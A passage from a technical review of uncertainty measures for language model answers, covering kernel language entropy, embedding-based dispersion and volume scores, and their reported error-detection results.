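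Von Neumann entropy captures how the similarities are arranged, which their average, though simpler, does not. Take two pairs of identical answers, with no similarity between the pairs. Two of the six comparisons score 1 and four score 0, so the average is 1/3. The scaled eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the entropy is 0.69. If all six comparisons instead score 1/3, the average is the same but the entropy is 1.24. The entropy therefore distinguishes two clear meanings from four loosely related ones. *Code-MUE* (2026) prefers it to average disagreement for a similar reason in comparing how a model's generated programs behave when run, an application that Nikitin and colleagues had left for later work.

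The entropy is an estimate from a few samples. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), which computes von Neumann entropy from sentence embeddings, describes such estimates as biased.

### From entailment labels to a kernel

A table of entailment judgments may not be a kernel, so Nikitin and colleagues treat the answers as points in a network, or graph, and derive a kernel from the links between them.

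They first run an entailment model, DeBERTa-Large-MNLI, on every pair of answers in both directions. Entailment counts 1, neutrality 0.5 and contradiction 0, and the strength of the link, $W_{ij}$, is the sum over the two directions:

| Labels in the two directions | Link strength |
|---|---|
| Entailment and entailment | 2 |
| Entailment and neutral | 1.5 |
| Neutral and neutral, or entailment and contradiction | 1 |
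| Neutral and contradiction | 0.5 |
| Contradiction and contradiction | 0 |

The method uses only the classifier's most probable label, so its similarities are graded but have just five levels. "1998" and "1 October 1998", which semantic entropy puts in separate groups, should get a link of 1.5.

The next step is to compute the graph Laplacian,

$$L = D - W, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j W_{ij},$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each answer's total link strength. If each answer $i$ has some number $u_i$ attached to it, the Laplacian measures how much that number differs from the numbers of linked answers:

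$$(Lu)_i = \sum_j W_{ij}(u_i - u_j).$$

When all the numbers are equal, the differences vanish, so one eigenvalue of $L$ is always 0. The others are never negative.

The Laplacian measures differences, so it has to be turned into a measure of similarity. The heat kernel does this with a matrix exponential:

$$K_t = e^{-tL} = I - tL + \tfrac{t^2}{2}L^2 - \cdots$$

The heat kernel $K_t$ is named after the equation for heat flow, $\partial u / \partial t + Lu = 0$. If one unit of heat starts at answer $i$ and flows along the links for a time $t$, then $(K_t)_{ij}$ is the amount at answer $j$. Heat moves quickly between strongly linked answers and not at all between answers with no path connecting them. Two answers that contradict each other can therefore still have some similarity if both are linked to a third.

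Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $L$ becomes $e^{-t\lambda}$, which is always positive, so the result is a valid kernel. This also works for the earlier three answers whose matches were not transitive. Their links are 2, 2 and 0, so the heat kernel at $t = 0.3$ has eigenvalues of 1, 0.55 and 0.17 before scaling. Unlike the groups, these eigenvalues don't depend on the order of the answers.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) explains why these eigenvalues track agreement. The second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$ measures how well connected the graph is. If it is large, all but one of the heat kernel's eigenvalues are close to 0, and the entropy is low. If the graph splits into unconnected parts, $L$ has one zero eigenvalue for each part, so the heat kernel has several eigenvalues equal to 1 and the entropy is high.

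Before computing the entropy, Nikitin and colleagues scale the kernel so that every diagonal entry is $1/n$ and the trace is 1:

$$\tilde K_{ij} = \frac{K_{ij}}{n\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}}.$$

Kernel language entropy is then $\mathrm{VNE}(\tilde K)$. For ten answers, the matrix calculations take almost no time compared with sampling the answers and running the entailment model. However, the method can require more comparisons than semantic entropy. If all ten answers agree, semantic entropy's grouping algorithm only compares each of the last nine with the first, which takes 18 passes through the classifier, while building the full graph takes 90.

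Nikitin and colleagues also tried the Matérn kernel, which comes from a related equation with random noise:

$$K_{\nu\kappa} = \left(\frac{2\nu}{\kappa^2} I + L\right)^{-\nu}.$$

Here $\kappa$ controls how far similarity spreads and $\nu$ controls how smoothly. As $\nu$ grows, the scaled eigenvalues approach those of a heat kernel with $t = \kappa^2/2$. The additional parameter $\nu$ makes the Matérn kernel more flexible, but the heat kernel did better overall in the paper's experiments.

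### Worked scores for ten answers

The scores in this part and the next are calculations from the formulas, not experimental results. They use the default $t = 0.3$ and assume the classifier gives the stated labels.

If every pair of $n$ answers has the same link strength $w$, the Laplacian has one eigenvalue of 0 and $n - 1$ eigenvalues of $nw$. The heat kernel's eigenvalues are therefore

$$1, \; e^{-tnw}, \; \dots, \; e^{-tnw}.$$

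For ten mutually neutral answers, $w = 1$ and $e^{-3} = 0.050$. Dividing the eigenvalues by their total, 1.448, gives one eigenvalue of 0.691 and nine of 0.034, so the entropy is 1.30. If all the answers contradict each other, there are no links, all ten eigenvalues are 0.1, and the entropy is $\ln 10 = 2.30$. If they all entail each other, the entropy is 0.15. The table also includes sets with two groups of five answers that entail each other within each group.

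| Ten answers | Discrete semantic entropy | Heat kernel, $t = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| All entail each other | 0 | 0.15 |
| Two groups, one entails the other | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Two groups, neutral to each other | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Two groups that contradict each other | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| All neutral to each other | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| All contradict each other | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The middle rows show the method's benefit. If five of a model's answers are "1998" and five are "1 October 1998", the score is 0.31. If the second five are "1999" instead, and the classifier detects the contradiction, the score is 1.37. Semantic entropy gives both sets the same score, because its grouping step discards the entailment model's distinction between neutrality and contradiction.

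Because neutrality gets half the weight of entailment, ten mutually neutral answers score slightly lower than two contradictory groups of five, although ten different answers would normally seem to show more uncertainty than two. The half weight makes sense if neutral answers usually add different correct details, as with James Hutton, but less sense if they are unrelated guesses that don't explicitly contradict each other.

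The four dates in case A should all have links of 1.5, which gives a score of 1.00. The four protein functions in case B score 1.39 if the classifier labels them contradictory and 1.21 if it labels them neutral. The gap between the cases is smaller than with the raw similarities, which gave 0.59 and 1.37, mainly because four answers are few for this value of $t$.

### The time parameter and the number of answers

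The value of $t$ determines how much the links affect the score. At $t = 0.1$, ten mutually neutral answers score 2.23, close to the maximum. At $t = 1$ they score 0.004, as if the model were nearly certain, because heat has spread almost evenly over the graph and the kernel treats the ten answers as nearly identical.

Nikitin and colleagues propose entropy convergence plots as a way to avoid this collapse without labeled data. They start with a fixed number of answers and no links, then compute the entropy after adding each link. They add the links either at random or by filling in one answer's links at a time. If $t$ is too large, the entropy drops to nearly zero after only a few links. Any value without such a drop is a candidate. The plots rule out bad values but don't show which value best separates right from wrong answers. The defaults are $t = 0.3$ for the heat kernel and $\nu = \kappa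 = 1$ for the Matérn kernel. With the Matérn defaults, ten answers score 1.68 if they all entail each other, 1.99 if they are all neutral and 2.30 if they all contradict each other, a much narrower range than the heat kernel's.

Other researchers have kept the default $t = 0.3$. *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples, uses it in its comparison with kernel language entropy. Sankalpana and colleagues also kept it when they replaced the entailment links with embedding similarities, but those similarities are at most 1, whereas the original links go up to 2. In their version, ten identical answers would score 1.30 instead of 0.15. The order of the scores may still be useful, but the same $t$ no longer has the same effect. Averaging the two directions of entailment instead of adding them would also halve the links, and $t$ would have to double to compensate.

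The score also depends on the number of samples $n$, because $n$ appears in the exponent $-tnw$. More answers create more links, so heat spreads faster.

| Number of answers | All entail | All neutral | All contradict | All neutral, divided by $\ln n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.35 | 1.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.30 | 2.30 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 3.00 | 0.11 |

Five mutually neutral answers score higher than ten, and twenty score far lower. Even five identical answers (0.68) score higher than ten answers split evenly between two neutral meanings (0.61). LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.kernel_language_entropy*, an independent implementation, divides the entropy by $\ln n$ by default. That puts the maximum at 1 for every sample size but widens the gap between mutually neutral sets of different sizes. This dependence on sample size doesn't affect comparisons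 between questions with the same number of samples, as in most experiments, but a threshold chosen with ten samples shouldn't be used with five or twenty.

Nikitin and colleagues also allow a normalized Laplacian, which divides out each answer's total link strength:

$$L_{\mathrm{n}} = (D^{+})^{1/2} L \,(D^{+})^{1/2},$$

where $D^{+}$ inverts the nonzero entries of $D$. If all links have the same strength and answers aren't linked to themselves, that strength cancels out. The eigenvalues of $L_{\mathrm{n}}$ are then 0 and $n/(n-1)$ for any $w$ above zero. Ten mutually neutral answers and ten equivalent ones both score 2.297 at $t = 0.3$, barely below the 2.303 for ten contradictory answers. Raising $t$ would lower the first two scores but keep them equal. Linking each answer to itself with strength 2 makes them differ by only about 0.001. Real sets of answers rarely have uniform links, so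 the normalized version can still carry some information, but it is a poor choice for distinguishing complete agreement from complete neutrality.

### How kernels can reproduce semantic entropy

Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any grouping of the answers, some kernel has a von Neumann entropy equal to the semantic entropy. Let the groups be $C_1, \dots, C_M$, with $m_i$ answers and probability $p(C_i \mid x)$ in group $i$. Arrange the answers by group and build a matrix with zeros between groups and one block for each group:

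$$K = \begin{pmatrix} K_1 & & 0 \\ & \ddots & \\ 0 & & K_M \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_i = \frac{p(C_i \mid x)}{m_i}\, J_{m_i},$$

where $J_{m_i}$ is an $m_i \times m_i$ matrix of ones. The eigenvalues of $J_{m_i}$ are $m_i$, once, and 0, repeated $m_i - 1$ times. Block $K_i$ therefore has a single nonzero eigenvalue, $p(C_i \mid x)$. The eigenvalues of a block-diagonal matrix are those of its blocks taken together, so the nonzero eigenvalues of $K$ are the group probabilities. They are positive and sum to one, which makes $K$ a valid kernel with unit trace, and

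$$\mathrm{VNE}(K) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(C_i \mid x) \ln p(C_i \mid x) = \mathrm{SE}(x).$$

The proof shows that kernels are more expressive than groups, because they can reproduce every semantic entropy score and also separate cases, such as A and B, that semantic entropy treats alike. The proof doesn't show that kernels detect errors better. For example, a kernel that gives every pair of answers a similarity of 1 is valid, but its entropy is always 0, so it can't detect errors. A particular kernel improves on semantic entropy only if the extra distinctions it makes are related to errors.

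The heat kernel also differs from the kernel in the proof. For three mutually contradictory groups of seven, two and one answers, it gives a score of 1.21 at $t = 0.3$, whereas discrete semantic entropy is 0.80. Heat hasn't fully spread within each group by then, so the kernel still treats equivalent answers as slightly different. As $t$ grows, the score falls to the discrete value of 0.80. But if even one weak path connects all the groups, a large enough $t$ drives the score to 0, because heat eventually spreads across all the answers. These results also depend on setting each diagonal entry to $1/n$. Dentan and colleagues instead divide the whole kernel by its trace, which at large $t$ would give each of these three groups a weight of 1/3 regardless of its size, and an entropy of 1.10.

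### Variants

The variant KLE-c first sorts the answers into groups and then builds the graph from the groups. The strength of a link between two groups is the sum of the link strengths between each answer in one and each answer in the other. Nikitin and colleagues use KLE-c in their opening illustration, where a model names Kolmogorov or Laplace, and recommend it because its matrices are smaller and easier to read. It saves little computation, because the matrix calculations are already fast and the links still need entailment labels for answers in different groups.

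Summing the links makes KLE-c sensitive to $t$. With two neutral groups of five answers, the link strength is 25, and the heat kernel's entropy at $t = 0.3$ is practically 0. With groups of nine and one, the strength is 9 and the entropy is 0.03, so the more even split gets the lower score. The normalized Laplacian keeps the entropy from falling to near 0, but for two groups it gives 0.65 at any nonzero link strength. These figures are again calculated from the formulas. Nikitin and colleagues report that the grouped variants they tested did better than semantic entropy.

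Another variant, $K_{\mathrm{FULL}}$, mixes the heat kernel with the block-diagonal kernel from the proof:

$$K_{\mathrm{FULL}} = \alpha K_{\mathrm{HEAT}} + (1 - \alpha) K_{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ by default. The heat kernel needs only the texts of the answers, but $K_{\mathrm{SE}}$ brings in the model's token probabilities. The entropy of the mixture is at least the weighted average of the two entropies, because von Neumann entropy is concave. For the two compatible dates above, using shares of the samples as group probabilities, the heat kernel gives 0.31, semantic entropy gives 0.69, and the mixture gives 0.70. For the contradictory dates, the mixture gives 1.09. Mixing keeps the distinction but shrinks it.

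Dentan and colleagues apply the same idea to single tokens, so that a score can point to a particular claim in a long answer. If a model could complete a price with either "699" or "499", the alternatives contradict each other, whereas "an" and "the" do not. To save time, they replace the entailment model with statistics on which tokens appear next to each other in Wikipedia. Tokens that share many neighbors tend to be alternatives for the same place in a sentence. They also weight the heat kernel by the token probabilities, so the entropy is high only if the probability is spread over several tokens and those tokens conflict. Across two benchmarks and 16 models, the method came second on average to a much slower one based on entailment. It was more precise than the slower method among the claims it flagged as most uncertain, averaging 78% precision against 69% when finding up to a fifth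 of the errors.

### The original experiments

Nikitin and colleagues tested kernel language entropy on all 60 combinations of 12 models and five datasets. The models, all from 2023, were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion, each with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). The datasets covered trivia (TriviaQA), biomedicine (BioASQ), Google searches (Natural Questions), questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP). The prompts included supporting text only for the arithmetic problems.

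Nikitin and colleagues used the usual ten samples plus one low-temperature answer, and used Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge whether the low-temperature answer matched the reference. This judge agreed with human raters in 90 of 100 cases, and with GPT-4 on 95% of the trivia answers from Llama 2 70B Chat. The prompt for the answering models requested a brief but complete sentence. Full sentences leave more room than one-word answers for added details that break two-way entailment, so they should favor graded similarity more.

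The table gives the AUROC for Llama 2 70B Chat, with uncertainty estimated from 1,000 random resamplings of the results. The P(True) baseline is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Heat kernel | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.03 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.03 |
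| SQuAD | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.03 |
| SVAMP | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.03 |

The heat kernel beat semantic entropy on every dataset, by 0.05 to 0.14. Its lead over P(True) was at most 0.02 on four of the five datasets, which is within the uncertainty, and was clearly larger only on TriviaQA. Asking this model about its answer worked almost as well as comparing ten samples. With Falcon 40B Instruct, however, P(True) scored 0.04 to 0.08 below the heat kernel on all five datasets.

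With that model, the heat kernel had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy on Natural Questions, at 0.76 ± 0.03 against 0.78 ± 0.03, while $K_{\mathrm{FULL}}$ matched semantic entropy at 0.78. On the other four datasets, the heat kernel had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, by margins ranging from 0.01 on TriviaQA to 0.11 on SVAMP.

Nikitin and colleagues base their main conclusion on how often one method beats another. The heat kernel had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 60 combinations, and $K_{\mathrm{FULL}}$ did in 77%. These results used parameters tuned on 100 labeled questions per dataset, except for SVAMP. With the default parameters, the heat kernel's share fell to 68% and $K_{\mathrm{FULL}}$'s rose to 83%, so the advantage doesn't depend on tuning. By their binomial test, a share of 62% or more is statistically significant. However, the test assumes that the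 60 combinations are independent. They come from three model families and share the same five sets of questions, so the evidence is weaker than the test implies. When Sankalpana and colleagues later retested the heat kernel on short answers, it had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in only 6 of 30 combinations.

The advantage was concentrated in the instruction-tuned models, where the heat kernel beat semantic entropy in 93% of the 30 combinations. On models without instruction tuning, the heat kernel won in half the combinations and $K_{\mathrm{FULL}}$ in 60%, which could easily be chance. Nikitin and colleagues call the gain on these models marginal and recommend including token probabilities when using them. They suspect that instruction tuning makes token probabilities less reliable, which would hurt semantic entropy but not the heat kernel. The results for discrete semantic entropy,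 which also ignores token probabilities, support this explanation. It beat ordinary semantic entropy in 93% of the combinations with tuned models but only 47% of the others.

The heat kernel also beat discrete semantic entropy in 90% of the combinations with tuned models. Neither method uses token probabilities, so unreliable probabilities can't be the whole explanation, and this difference must come from how the methods treat the entailment labels. It could come from giving credit for one-way entailment, separating neutrality from contradiction, or both. The experiments don't isolate these effects.

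To test whether finer grading helps, Nikitin and colleagues also built the links from DeBERTa's probabilities instead of its most probable labels, as part of a comparison of design choices over 48 combinations. All the versions beat semantic entropy, but the heat kernel with five levels of link strength did best overall. DeBERTa's labels agree with human raters about 80% of the time, while the raters agree with each other 87% of the time. Nikitin and colleagues expect that a stronger model such as GPT-4 would improve the kernel but cost more.

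## Average similarity, radius and volume in embedding space

Kernel language entropy needs an entailment model, a graph and a set of eigenvalues. Several other methods directly measure how far the embeddings of the sampled answers spread. Some average the similarities between the embeddings, some measure their distances from a common center, and some compute the volume they span.

### Predictive kernel entropy

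Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, average the similarities of all pairs of answers and reverse the sign. For answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a kernel $k$, their predictive kernel entropy is

$$-\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \ne i} k(a_i, a_j).$$

With cosine similarity as the kernel, the score is −0.8 in case A and −0.1 in case B. The sum leaves out comparisons of an answer with itself, which makes the estimate unbiased, unlike discrete semantic entropy. Its average over many repetitions approaches the model's true value, even when each repetition uses few samples.

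The formula comes from kernel scores, a family of loss functions for predictions that are whole distributions. If $P$ is the model's distribution over answers, $Y'$ and $Y''$ are two independent samples from it, and $y$ is the correct answer, the kernel score is

$$S_k(P, y) = \mathbb{E}\,[k(Y', Y'')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[k(Y', y)].$$

A lower score is better. The first term is the average similarity between samples, and predictive kernel entropy is the negative of this term. The second term lowers the score when samples resemble the correct answer.

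In this derivation, when two sets of samples are equally close to the correct answer, the more varied set gets the better kernel score. Spread therefore signals error only if answers also move away from the correct one as they spread out. The derivation doesn't show that they do, so this has to be checked for each task. Gruber and Buettner found a correlation of about 0.95 between predictive kernel entropy and the kernel score for a model that draws handwritten digits. For a text-to-speech model, the correlation was also strong but negative, because the model's distribution was too narrow on the sentences it handled badly.

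Their main theorem splits the expected kernel score into three parts. Let $Q$ be the true distribution of answers and $\hat P$ the distribution of a trained model, which would come out differently with other training data or other starting weights. Write $\lVert P \rVert_k^2$ for the average similarity of two samples from $P$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[S_k(\hat P, Y)] = \underbrace{-\lVert Q \rVert_k^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\hat P] - Q \rVert_k^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat P - \mathbb{E}[\hat P] \rVert_k^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

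Noise is the variety in the correct answers themselves. Bias is the distance between the truth and the average trained model. Variance is the disagreement between separately trained models, so estimating it takes several models. Predictive kernel entropy can be estimated from one model, so Gruber and Buettner propose it for practical use.

Spread is not enough to detect bias. For example, if a question has one correct answer and the kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, then for a single fixed model the variance is 0 and the noise is −1.

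| Model's answers | Predictive kernel entropy | Bias | Kernel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Half right, half one wrong answer | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always the same wrong answer | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The first and last models have the best and worst possible kernel scores but the same entropy.

Gruber and Buettner observed something similar in trained models. They trained 20 diffusion models on handwritten digits after cutting zeros to about 1% of the images. After five epochs, the models stopped drawing zeros properly. The bias rose, but the variance kept falling and so did not reveal the failure. When the rare digit was 2 or 3, the models did not collapse this way, although the bias was still higher than usual.

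The question-answering experiments used six OPT models from 2022, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and questions from TriviaQA and from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about supplied passages. Each model generated ten answers per TriviaQA question and twenty per CoQA question, sampled at temperature 0.5. An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L with the reference was above 0.3. With a small encoder, e5-small-v2, predictive kernel entropy had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, P(True) and average ROUGE-L in almost all combinations of model and dataset.

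Replacing the Gaussian kernel with cosine similarity or a polynomial kernel made little difference, though a Laplacian kernel often did worse. Gruber and Buettner conclude that effort should go into the encoder. Their evidence for this is modest, since five encoders performed about equally well on CoQA. Two of the five did better on TriviaQA, but both had been trained on TriviaQA's training questions.

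They also tried a kernel that needs no encoder and counts the two-token sequences that two answers share. It did worse than embeddings but beat average ROUGE-L in 11 of 12 combinations. With the largest model, its AUROC was 0.70 on CoQA and 0.69 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.64 for average ROUGE-L on both.

### Semantic embedding uncertainty

Grewal and colleagues subtract the average cosine from 1 and call the result semantic embedding uncertainty:

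$$\mathrm{SEU} = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$. The score is 0.2 in case A and 0.9 in case B. It equals predictive kernel entropy with a cosine kernel, plus 1, so the two rank questions identically and have the same AUROC.

Grewal and colleagues tested semantic embedding uncertainty on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with five answers per question at temperature 0.5. The three datasets were TriviaQA, NQ Open (real search queries with short answers) and a similar set called Flan QA. Semantic embedding uncertainty had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

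For NQ Open, they also compared the two scores as yes-or-no tests. They set each score's threshold to maximize the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

| Model | Score | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Embedding | 77.7% | 26.1% | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic entropy | 65.4% | 16.6% | 48.9 |
| Phi 3.5 | Embedding | 75.7% | 22.0% | 53.7 |
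| Phi 3.5 | Semantic entropy | 66.7% | 17.4% | 49.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Embedding | 73.5% | 32.9% | 40.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Semantic entropy | 55.7% | 22.6% | 33.1 |

A looser threshold on any score accepts more right answers and more wrong ones. The higher acceptance of right answers therefore does not by itself show that semantic entropy overestimates uncertainty, though Grewal and colleagues take it as evidence of this. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is a fairer comparison, and the embedding score's gap is 3 to 7 percentage points larger. Semantic entropy's stricter threshold could be preferable where errors do serious harm. If half of Llama's answers were right, 80% of the answers accepted by semantic entropy would be right, against 75% for the embedding score.

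Grewal and colleagues also developed a version that avoids sampling multiple answers. They fine-tuned each language model on TriviaQA together with a small network that predicts a distribution over the embedding of the complete answer. At each token the model generates, the method draws several vectors from this distribution and computes their average cosine similarity. The score is 1 minus the median of these averages, adjusted for length. It outperformed the average token probability of a single answer on both datasets they tried, but generally did worse than the five-sample score, except on Mistral. Unlike the sampling version, it requires access to the model's weights.

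### Kernel bandwidth

The Gaussian kernel that Gruber and Buettner used has a setting that plain cosines lack:

$$k(u, v) = e^{-\gamma \lVert u - v \rVert^2}, \qquad \lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v),$$

where the second equation holds for vectors of length one. The number $\gamma$ sets the bandwidth, which is how far apart two vectors can be and still count as similar. A large $\gamma$ means a narrow bandwidth.

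| Cosine | $\gamma = 0.1$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 10$ | $\gamma = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 (the two mitochondria sentences) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 (case A) | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 (case B) | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At $\gamma = 1$, the two sentences about mitochondria count as nearly identical. At $\gamma = 100$, they count as effectively unrelated, and cases A and B both get the maximum uncertainty. The bandwidth that worked best for Sankalpana and colleagues is also narrow, equivalent to a $\gamma$ above 46.

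When $\gamma$ is small, $k$ is approximately $1 - 2\gamma(1 - \cos(u,v))$, so its average ranks questions in the same order as the average cosine. This may be why Gruber and Buettner found so little difference between the two kernels. When $\gamma$ is very large, only identical vectors count as similar, and the average becomes the share of pairs that match exactly. The answers are then split into hard groups again, under a much stricter criterion than an entailment model would apply.

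Between the extremes, the kernel can separate sets that the average cosine can't, such as the earlier example of two identical pairs and four loosely related answers. At $\gamma = 1$, one minus the average kernel value is 0.58 for the two pairs and 0.74 for the loosely related answers. But no bandwidth can correct an encoder that gives contradictory sentences a higher cosine than paraphrases, because the kernel value always rises with the cosine.

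### Distance from the center

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, measure how far the answers lie from their average. They scale each embedding $u_i$ to length one, compute the mean vector $\bar u$, and add up the distances:

$$\mathrm{RDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert u_i - \bar u \rVert_1.$$

This is the radial dispersion score. The subscript 1 means that the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, not the straight-line distance. A weighted version multiplies each distance by a probability $p_i$, derived from the answer's average token log-probability, and uses the same weights to compute the mean.

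Squaring straight-line distances and averaging them would give nothing new, since

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert u_i - \bar u \rVert_2^2 = 1 - \lVert \bar u \rVert_2^2 = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathrm{SEU}.$$

Nguyen, Gupta and Le include this quantity as a baseline called EigenEmbed. When the number of samples is fixed, EigenEmbed ranks questions in exactly the same order as semantic embedding uncertainty, so their experiments also test that score.

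Leaving the distances unsquared changes the ranking. Ten answers, nine identical and one unrelated (a cosine of 0), have a semantic embedding uncertainty of 0.2, the same as ten answers with a cosine of 0.8 between every pair. But the sum of straight-line distances is 2.55 for the first set and 4.24 for the second. Unsquared distances therefore give a single stray sample less weight, which seems sensible at a temperature of 1, where an occasional odd answer is weak evidence of an error.

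The coordinate-wise distance is harder to justify. The vector (1, 0) has a coordinate-wise length of 1, but turning it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a length of 1.41. Rotating all the embeddings together would therefore change the score without changing any cosine. Nguyen, Gupta and Le argue that their score stays informative when answers point in opposite directions and the mean vector is zero, a case in which EigenEmbed always equals its maximum of 1. But the sum of straight-line distances is then also fixed, at $n$, so any remaining variation in their score comes from how the vectors line up with the axes. Such cases should also be rare, since different answers to one question tend to have positive cosines.

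Nguyen, Gupta and Le tested four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters: Falcon3, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2. They sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and embedded them with a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four models.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Average cosine (EigenEmbed) | Radial dispersion | Weighted radial dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
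| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Embeddings helped most on the science questions. Semantic entropy performed close to chance on GPQA, as one would expect if nearly every answer landed in its own group. On plain arithmetic, where two answers are either the same number or not, average cosine similarity did no better than semantic entropy.

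The embedding scores differ much less from one another. Their overall averages are 0.776 for EigenEmbed, 0.782 for straight-line distances, 0.789 for coordinate-wise distances and 0.797 with probability weights. In another experiment, with Falcon3 on SVAMP, radial dispersion scored 0.947 with ten samples, 0.913 with twenty and 0.934 with forty. More samples should give a better estimate, so these swings of 0.02 to 0.03 are probably chance. They are at least as large as the differences between the averages.

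### Semantic volume

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, treat the embeddings as the edges of a box with slanted sides, called a parallelepiped, and measure its volume. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are the embeddings, scaled to length one, then $V^\top V$ is the table of their cosines, known as the Gram matrix, and its determinant is the squared volume. For two vectors at an angle $\theta$, the determinant is $1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The score is

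$$\ln \det\left(V^\top V + \varepsilon I\right), \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-10}.$$

Before this step, Li and colleagues use principal component analysis to reduce the embeddings to 20 dimensions.

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. In case A it is $3.4 \times 0.2^3 = 0.027$, and in case B it is $1.3 \times 0.9^3 = 0.948$. The scores are −3.60 and −0.05. The maximum score is 0, which occurs when the vectors are at right angles.

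A product is sensitive to its smallest factor. If two answers are identical, so are their embeddings, the box is flat, and one eigenvalue is 0. The constant $\varepsilon$ is there to keep the logarithm finite, but it then sets most of the score. Suppose the fourth answer in case B is replaced with a copy of the third. The other three eigenvalues multiply to 1.94, so the score is

$$\ln 1.94 + \ln 10^{-10} = 0.66 - 23.03 = -22.4.$$

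With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ it would be −13.2. Either way, three unrelated answers and one repeat look far more certain than the four compatible dates in case A.

Each additional repeat lowers the score by about another 23, so for short answers the method largely counts distinct strings. The score should fall when answers repeat, because repeats indicate agreement, but the size of the drop is arbitrary. Adding a period to one of two identical answers might lower their cosine from 1 to 0.99, which would raise the score by about 18.

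Whether $\varepsilon$ is negligible depends on how it compares with the smallest eigenvalue of $V^\top V$, but Li and colleagues call it negligible because it is tiny compared with the largest. They also report that exact repeats were rare in their samples, which came from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at temperature 1. A larger model that knows the answer to a short factual question would probably repeat itself more often.

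Li and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for using the determinant. If the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, their differential entropy (entropy extended to continuous quantities) depends on the log-determinant of the covariance matrix. From this, Li and colleagues conclude that semantic volume equals the entropy up to a constant. But the term they drop as constant contains the total variance of the embeddings, which differs from question to question, so the equivalence is looser than they suggest.

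On 5,000 TriviaQA questions, half of which the model had answered correctly, semantic volume had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy and 0.733 for average word overlap. On SQuAD, its AUROC was 0.688, compared with 0.649 for semantic entropy.

Li and colleagues also used the method to detect ambiguous questions. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 20 expanded versions of each question, then measured the volume of those versions instead of the volume of answers. On CLAMBER, a benchmark with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous questions, the method classified 58.0% of questions correctly, against 50.2% for semantic entropy and 57.3% for the best ChatGPT prompt. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.691, only slightly above the 0.667 that labeling every question ambiguous would give.

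### Geometric volume

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, measure a different volume. They first look for a small number of extreme points, called archetypes, that enclose the answers. Each archetype is a weighted average of the actual embeddings, and each embedding should be approximately a weighted average of the archetypes. If the rows of $X$ are the embeddings, the method searches for weights $A$ and $B$ that minimize

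$$\lVert X - ABX \rVert^2,$$

where all weights are at least 0 and each row sums to 1. The rows of $BX$ are the archetypes. Their convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains them, and the score is

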